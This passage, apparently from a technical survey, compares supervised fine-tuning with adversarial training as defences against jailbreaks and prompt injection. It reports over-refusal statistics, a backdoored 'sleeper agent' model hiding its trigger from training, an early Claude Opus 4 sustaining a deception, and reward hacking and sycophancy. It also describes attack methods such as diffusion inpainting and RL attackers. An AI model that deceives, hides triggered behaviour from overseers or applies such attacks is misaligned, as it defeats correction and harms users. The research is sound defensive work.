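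The evidence that individual words cause false refusals is weaker. Li and colleagues report that words common in attacks raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from external filters. For the models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, the change ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12. The filter comparison also used different sets of prompts. When the researchers removed the suspicious words from the same prompts, the refusal rate of the worst-affected filter, LakeraGuard, fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its refusals must have had another cause.

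### Attacks outside the training data

Hu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, in which a hardened model misses an unfamiliar attack. Their strongest attack, called inpainting, used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave this model a harmful answer and had it write requests that might naturally lead to that answer. The table shows how often inpainting and an older gradient search succeeded on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. The last column counts the requests for which at least one of the five attacks tested succeeded.

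| Training | Gradient search (GCG) | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT, which combines token and embedding attacks | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

A developer who tested the CAT-trained model only with gradient search would have thought it almost secure. Hu and colleagues argue that methods like CAT search thoroughly around each training request but start from too few kinds of request. Their method, DAT, first uses the diffusion model to generate many varied requests, then applies CAT to them. When they increased the number of requests for each harmful behaviour from one to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, and the XSTest score stayed about the same.

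The requests also had to be effective. Training on the 16 best of 1,000 generated requests for each behaviour gave 78% robustness to inpainting, while training on the 16 worst gave 39%. Training on even one good request gave 46%.

However, DAT, unlike the other methods, trained on requests from the same kind of program that produced the inpainting attack, so this attack wasn't new for DAT. Training a model on the diffusion requests without altered embeddings helped against the inpainting attack, but an attack that makes random changes to the text still succeeded 88% of the time.

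Some defences do work against kinds of attack they were not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that selects and rescales parts of a model's attention layers. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when trained on three families of attack. In both cases, it also refused about 10% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Training on disguised requests made little difference to these results, which suggests that the defence detected something plain and disguised requests had in common.

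SecPO's results support the same conclusion for prompt injections. Its training data came from random pairs of tasks, so the planted instruction was usually unrelated to the user's request. Chen and colleagues tested the trained Qwen model on 481 cases in which the instruction and the request were closely related. In one, the user wants a diagnosis for a patient and the planted text asks for a plausible but wrong one. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the Meta-SecAlign version and 58.8% for the undefended model, which suggests that the SecPO model had learned more than to ignore unrelated instructions.

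Distinguishing harmless instructions from attacks is harder. Chen and colleagues list three possible goals for a defence. The model can ignore instructions in outside text, treat them as material to work on, or follow them only when they fit what the user asked for. SecPO trains models to do the first, and the researchers consider the third an open problem. A model that ignores outside instructions will also ignore some that its user wanted it to follow.

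### Faults behind a hidden trigger

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that someone finds. Hubinger and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave normally most of the time but harmfully when the prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024. Then they tried to remove the harmful behaviour without using the trigger.

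The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which harmful behaviour set off by a trigger could survive supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the harmful behaviour stopped on the inputs used in that training but continued when the real trigger was present.

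A harmless example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone has trained an assistant to summarise a calendar in rhyme whenever it contains an event called "heron walk", and the assistant sometimes also rhymes for "heron talk". Red-teamers find the "heron talk" case, and the developer trains the assistant to write a plain summary there. Two rules now fit the training data equally well: never rhyme, or rhyme only for "heron walk". The assistant already nearly follows the second rule, so it needs only a small change to follow it exactly. Later tests then find no rhymes, and the fault is harder to discover.

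The experiment shows that standard methods can fail to remove an existing fault, and that a failure rate of zero in testing doesn't prove the fault is gone. It doesn't estimate how often such faults arise in ordinary training, because the researchers planted this one.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations rather than its input, so it can be used to train against an unknown trigger. If the trigger works by producing activations similar to the perturbed ones, the training should weaken it.

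*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports a test on five models with different planted triggers. The researchers trained each model with ordinary DPO and with DPO plus changes to four of its layers, without using the triggers. A reward model then scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for one of the five:

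| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | −7.0 |
| DPO | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| DPO with latent adversarial training | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Ordinary DPO made the answers look safest when the trigger was absent but left much of the hidden behaviour in place. In another model, it strengthened the behaviour. Adding the latent attacks greatly reduced the behaviour in all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

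The researchers suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on that paper's models. Their triggers were fixed strings of characters, all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what kind of harm to look for. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden fault does can't aim the latent attack at it. Hu and colleagues later found that inpainting beat latent adversarial training 94% of the time. Their result concerns jailbreaks, but it also shows that resisting changes to the activations doesn't protect a model from every input.

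Another experiment in the same work suggests that training often hides an ability without removing it. The researchers trained models to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples from the material they were meant to forget. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained with standard methods, and 59.9% in those trained with latent adversarial training. Chat models whose refusals weakened after harmless fine-tuning had also kept much of what they seemed to have lost.

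*Sleeper Agents* can be read as a warning about all training that scores a model on its behaviour. Such training can't penalise a response that never occurs during it, however the model acquired that response. An outsider could also plant a fault by poisoning the training data, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful data can pass safety screening.

The result may instead depend on the set-up. The researchers gave their models a clear trigger and many examples of what to do when it appeared, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to provide these. An accidental fault would probably occur under less sharply defined conditions, so red-teamers would be more likely to find it. The survey mentions one case that nobody is said to have planted, an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. But the deception persisted within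 a conversation, which doesn't show whether further training could have removed the behaviour.

The second reading is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a forecast, but it doesn't rebut the point about what training can penalise. The model trained with CAT had no planted trigger. It answered none of the harmful requests when Hu and colleagues made them directly, but 88% after the diffusion model reworded them. Nothing suggests deception, but the model's developers would still have needed the right inputs to find the fault.

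## How the two kinds of training compare

SFT on ordinary demonstrations and adversarial training can use the same software and even the same loss. The differences that matter when planning a project are where the examples come from, what they protect against and how soon the work has to be repeated.

| | SFT on ordinary demonstrations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Typical requests with good answers | A working model, a source of attacks, a rule for recognising failure, and the right behaviour for each attack |
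| What it changes | How the model handles requests in general | How it behaves when something in the input pushes it towards a mistake |
| How far the change carries | To similar tasks, and sometimes to new ones | To attacks like those in training, unreliably to new kinds |
| Main cost | Writing and checking answers | Searching for attacks and testing with fresh ones |
| Typical faults | Copied mistakes, forgotten skills, invented facts, shallow refusals | Over-refusal, abandoned tasks, reliance on the wording of known attacks |
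| When to repeat it | When the tasks, guidelines or base model change | After any further training, and when new attacks appear |

A developer can write demonstrations before a model exists and reuse them for the next, but an attack is useful for training only if it works on the current model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) kept only the harmful requests that a model refused when plain and answered when disguised. That left 830 to 1,330 examples per model, depending on how readily the model refused.

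Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model a task, such as summarising a calendar. Adversarial training mostly protects behaviour that the model already shows on clean inputs, so it is a poor way to teach a new task.

How broadly supervised fine-tuning generalizes depends on the data and the length of training. Adversarial training protects against a new attack to the extent that the attack resembles those used in training, and a change as simple as moving the attack text can defeat that protection.

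Most of the money spent on supervised fine-tuning goes towards producing answers. In adversarial training, searching for attacks and testing the model can cost more than the training itself. For the jailbreak experiments in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) spent about 0.3 hours fine-tuning three models on recorded answers and 16 hours training three on their own newly generated answers. Training the attackers used to test them took 45 hours.

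Users notice many of SFT's faults in normal use and complain about them. They also notice over-refusal, but nobody notices an attack that training missed until someone tries it. Results also depend on the learning method. In PIPETTE's tests, SFT on attacks gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than RL but did more harm to performance on ordinary tasks.

Demonstrations go out of date more slowly than attacks, because each round of training changes which attacks work. Irpan and colleagues write that demonstrations can go out of date when the developer's guidelines change or when the answers come from a model that is now too weak. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to stop agreeing with users' wrong answers. Its score on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 89.1% when it was trained on its own fresh answers. In their jailbreak experiments,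 using old answers mattered much less. The model scored 84.9% after training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one generation older, and 85.4% after training on its own.

### The same loss on plain and disguised requests

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) comes close to a controlled comparison because it used the same SFT loss for plain and adversarial examples. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general demonstrations and added different sets of safety examples. The plain examples were direct requests, while the adversarial ones disguised requests using tactics taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. Both kinds included harmful requests paired with refusals and similar-looking harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

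| Safety examples added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Both, without the harmless requests | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both, with the harmless requests | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples barely helped against disguised requests. More surprisingly, a model that had learned to refuse disguised harmful requests still answered a fifth of the undisguised ones. Leaving harmless requests out of training gave the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks.

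The same program wrote the disguised requests for training and testing, which favors the models trained on them. Much of their advantage carried over to a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, where attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time after training on plain examples and 16.0% after training on disguised ones. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer reasoning models, where training on jailbreaks that had already worked gave a lower attack success rate and higher utility than training on the original harmful requests.

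### Whether a larger model needs less adversarial training

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, asked whether developers could make models robust simply by fine-tuning larger ones. Its first report, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), covered the Pythia family of open models. Larger models tended to resist attacks better, but random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Robustness improved clearly with size only after adversarial training.

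The later version is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. In six tasks, the models sorted text, for example into spam and ordinary email, and a seventh task tested refusals. Programs attacked the models by adding a short string of tokens to the text.

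Larger models were not reliably harder to fool when fine-tuned only on clean examples. On film reviews, a gradient search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million.

The researchers then ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed level or improved.

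Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. A large model is therefore the better choice when attacks are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand.

Robustness from adversarial training carried over to a different attack program that also added tokens at the end of the input. When the attack text was placed 90% of the way through the input, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task and small ones kept less. No Pythia model reliably resisted attack text placed at the beginning.

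Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' costs. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the results roughly follow

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s<1$$

for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the training compute would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain ground. The constant $k$ was higher for larger models, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That is a long extrapolation from text classifiers and one style of attack. The slope could also improve with cheaper training methods, such as those that perturb embeddings.

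### Copied refusals without copied robustness

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, attacked 13 open chat models and several they had fine-tuned. They used a gradient search to find a string of tokens that made a model answer 25 harmful requests. Some of the models had learned to refuse through SFT alone, while others, including Llama 2 Chat, had also gone through preference optimisation or RL.

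One of the researchers' own models is an especially clear example of refusal without robustness. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on conversations in which Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the responses. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently as Llama 2 7B Chat. But after 100 steps of the search, the ASR had risen by at least 40 percentage points for this model and the other SFT models shown, and not at all for Llama 2 7B Chat.

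The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation on robustness, because several of the stronger models had also been red-teamed extensively during development and so had trained against attacks. When Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with SFT and with DPO, the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suggest that the model or dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well.

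Llama 2 7B Chat wasn't robust in general either, since Qi and colleagues often got past its refusals by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. The token search does show that a team can't judge an SFT model's robustness from its refusals of plain requests.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training combines imitation with adversarial inputs. The developer takes a plain request $x$ that the model handles well and a disguised version $\tilde x$ that it handles badly. The model answers $x$, and training makes it give the same answer $y$ to $\tilde x$:

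$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$$

StruQ's loss for prompt injection has the same form. For a jailbreak, $y$ is the refusal that the model already gives to the plain request, so nobody has to write it.

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also tried matching the model's activations instead of its words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{l,t}\;\big\|h_\theta(\tilde x)_{l,t}-h_0(x)_{l,t}\big\|^2$$

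Here $h_{l,t}$ is the activation in layer $l$ at token $t$, and $h_0$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The DPO version treats the answer to the plain request as better than the answer to the disguised request.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests answered |
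|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 63.8% |

Training the model to match outputs nearly stopped the jailbreaks, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The researchers had left harmless requests that resemble harmful ones out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce these refusals. The results of *WildTeaming at Scale* support this.

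Two studies from May 2026 tested consistency training against attackers that adapt. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied both versions to five reasoning models and extended them to prompt injection. On Qwen3 8B, fixed injections succeeded 64.8% of the time before training, 2.5% after training to match outputs and 0.7% after training to match activations. When an attacker was trained by RL against each of these three models and given eight attempts per case, it succeeded 96.3%, 94.4% and 59.3% of the time, respectively. On Gemma 4 E4B, this attacker succeeded in nearly every case, whichever method was used.

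Matching activations also worked better against adaptive jailbreaks on most of the models, the reverse of the Gemini result. One likely reason is that the two methods train on different tokens. Matching outputs trains the model on a whole chain of reasoning followed by a refusal. When Shah and colleagues replaced that reasoning with text that argued for complying, most of the models trained this way complied. Matching activations trains only about six tokens, just before the reasoning starts, and models trained this way still refused at least 98% of the time in the same test. However, matching activations also reduced general ability more. When Qwen3 8B was trained against jailbreaks, its MMLU score fell from 80.3% to 75.0% with matching activations and to 79.3% with matching outputs. The researchers didn't test agents.

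Han and colleagues kept the paired requests but made the training on-policy. The model writes its own answer to the disguised request, and a frozen copy that sees the plain request scores each token:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A large $\delta_t$ marks a token that the disguise made more likely, and training lowers its probability. The training set had 100 harmful requests with disguised versions. After training, an RL attacker broke the SFT version on about 12% of new requests for Qwen3 4B and 4% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0% and 1% for the on-policy version. The gap is wider in the paper's abstract, where the SFT version resists only 87% of attacks on average.

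On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, both versions resisted the attacker, but the SFT version's scores on science, maths and instruction-following fell below 10%. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of this difference.

The attacker affects the results as much as the training method does. Both 2026 studies matched outputs on Qwen3 8B using about 100 jailbreak pairs. One study's attacker broke the trained model on 4% of requests, and the other's, which had up to 40 attempts per request, did so on 30%.

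Consistency training also preserves whatever the model does on the plain input, including its faults, so a developer has to check the model's plain answers before using them as targets. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, tested seven methods of this general kind on 108 models that the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Training generally reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. Han and colleagues did reduce sycophancy, from 15.4% to 8.1%, by pairing each question with a version in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

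### Why SFT usually comes first

An attack reveals little about a model that can't do the task anyway, so Howe and colleagues counted an attack only if the model had handled the same example correctly beforehand. Many methods use the model's answer to the clean input as the target for the attacked one, so SFT has to make that answer good first. Running adversarial training late also helps because fine-tuning after it can weaken refusals, even when the data is harmless.

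Developers change the order when they already have suitable attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* combined ordinary and adversarial examples in a single round of SFT on a base model. This is simple and takes little compute, but the attacks can't target weaknesses that appear during training. OpenAI included attacks among many other tasks in GPT-5.6's RL. PIPETTE's full method starts with a short round of SFT that teaches the model to check for planted instructions.

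A company that fine-tunes a released model has to train in the reverse order, because the original developer has already done the adversarial training. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how well their defences work after such fine-tuning. The company can mix attacked examples into its own demonstrations or add a short round of adversarial training at the end.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a shop has $60,000 to adapt a released model as a customer-service assistant. All figures in this example are illustrative. The assistant will handle 50,000 ordinary requests a month, and each wrong answer costs $2 of staff time. Red-teaming here includes finding attacks, training on them and testing the result.

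If the assistant only chats, the shop expects 100 jailbreak attempts a month and a cost of $20 for each success, mostly for staff to deal with an embarrassing reply. If it also reads email and makes payments, the shop expects 500 malicious emails a month and a loss of $300 for each success. With an error rate $e$, an ASR $s$, $n$ attacks and a cost $c$ per success, the monthly loss is

$$50{,}000\times e\times 2 \;+\; n\times s\times c$$

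For simplicity, the table uses the same error rates and ASRs for both versions of the assistant.

| Demonstrations / red-teaming (illustrative) | Wrong answers | ASR | Monthly loss, chat only | Monthly loss, email and payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54,000 / $6,000 | 4% | 20% | $4,400 | $34,000 |
| $42,000 / $18,000 | 5% | 8% | $5,160 | $17,000 |
| $24,000 / $36,000 | 8% | 4% | $8,080 | $14,000 |

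For the chat assistant, the first split is best. It spends $54,000 on 3,600 checked demonstrations about orders, returns and deliveries, at $15 per demonstration. The other $6,000 pays for a few days of jailbreak attempts, some harmless requests that resemble them, and a final test. Shifting more money to red-teaming would prevent a few embarrassing replies but lead to many more wrong answers about returns.

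For the assistant that makes payments, the last split is best. The shop could spend $16,000 on a simulated inbox and payment system in which a program checks where the money went, $12,000 on attack programs and training, and $8,000 on testers who use other methods. The training should reward the assistant only when it both ignores the planted instruction and finishes the customer's task.

A safeguard outside the model can change which split is best. Suppose an employee must approve large payments, which cuts the average loss from a successful attack to $50. The three monthly losses become $9,000, $7,000 and $9,000, so the middle split is best. Even if the approvals cost $1,000 a month, the total is $8,000, compared with $14,000 for the best split without them.

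The number of attacks is the hardest figure to estimate, because someone who finds an email that works can keep sending it until the shop notices. If the shop received 2,000 malicious emails a month instead of 500, with approvals in place, the three splits would lead to losses of $24,000, $13,000 and $12,000, not counting the cost of approvals. The last split would again be slightly better. The shop should hold back some of the red-teaming money until after launch, when it can use its logs to see how many attacks arrive and what kind they are.
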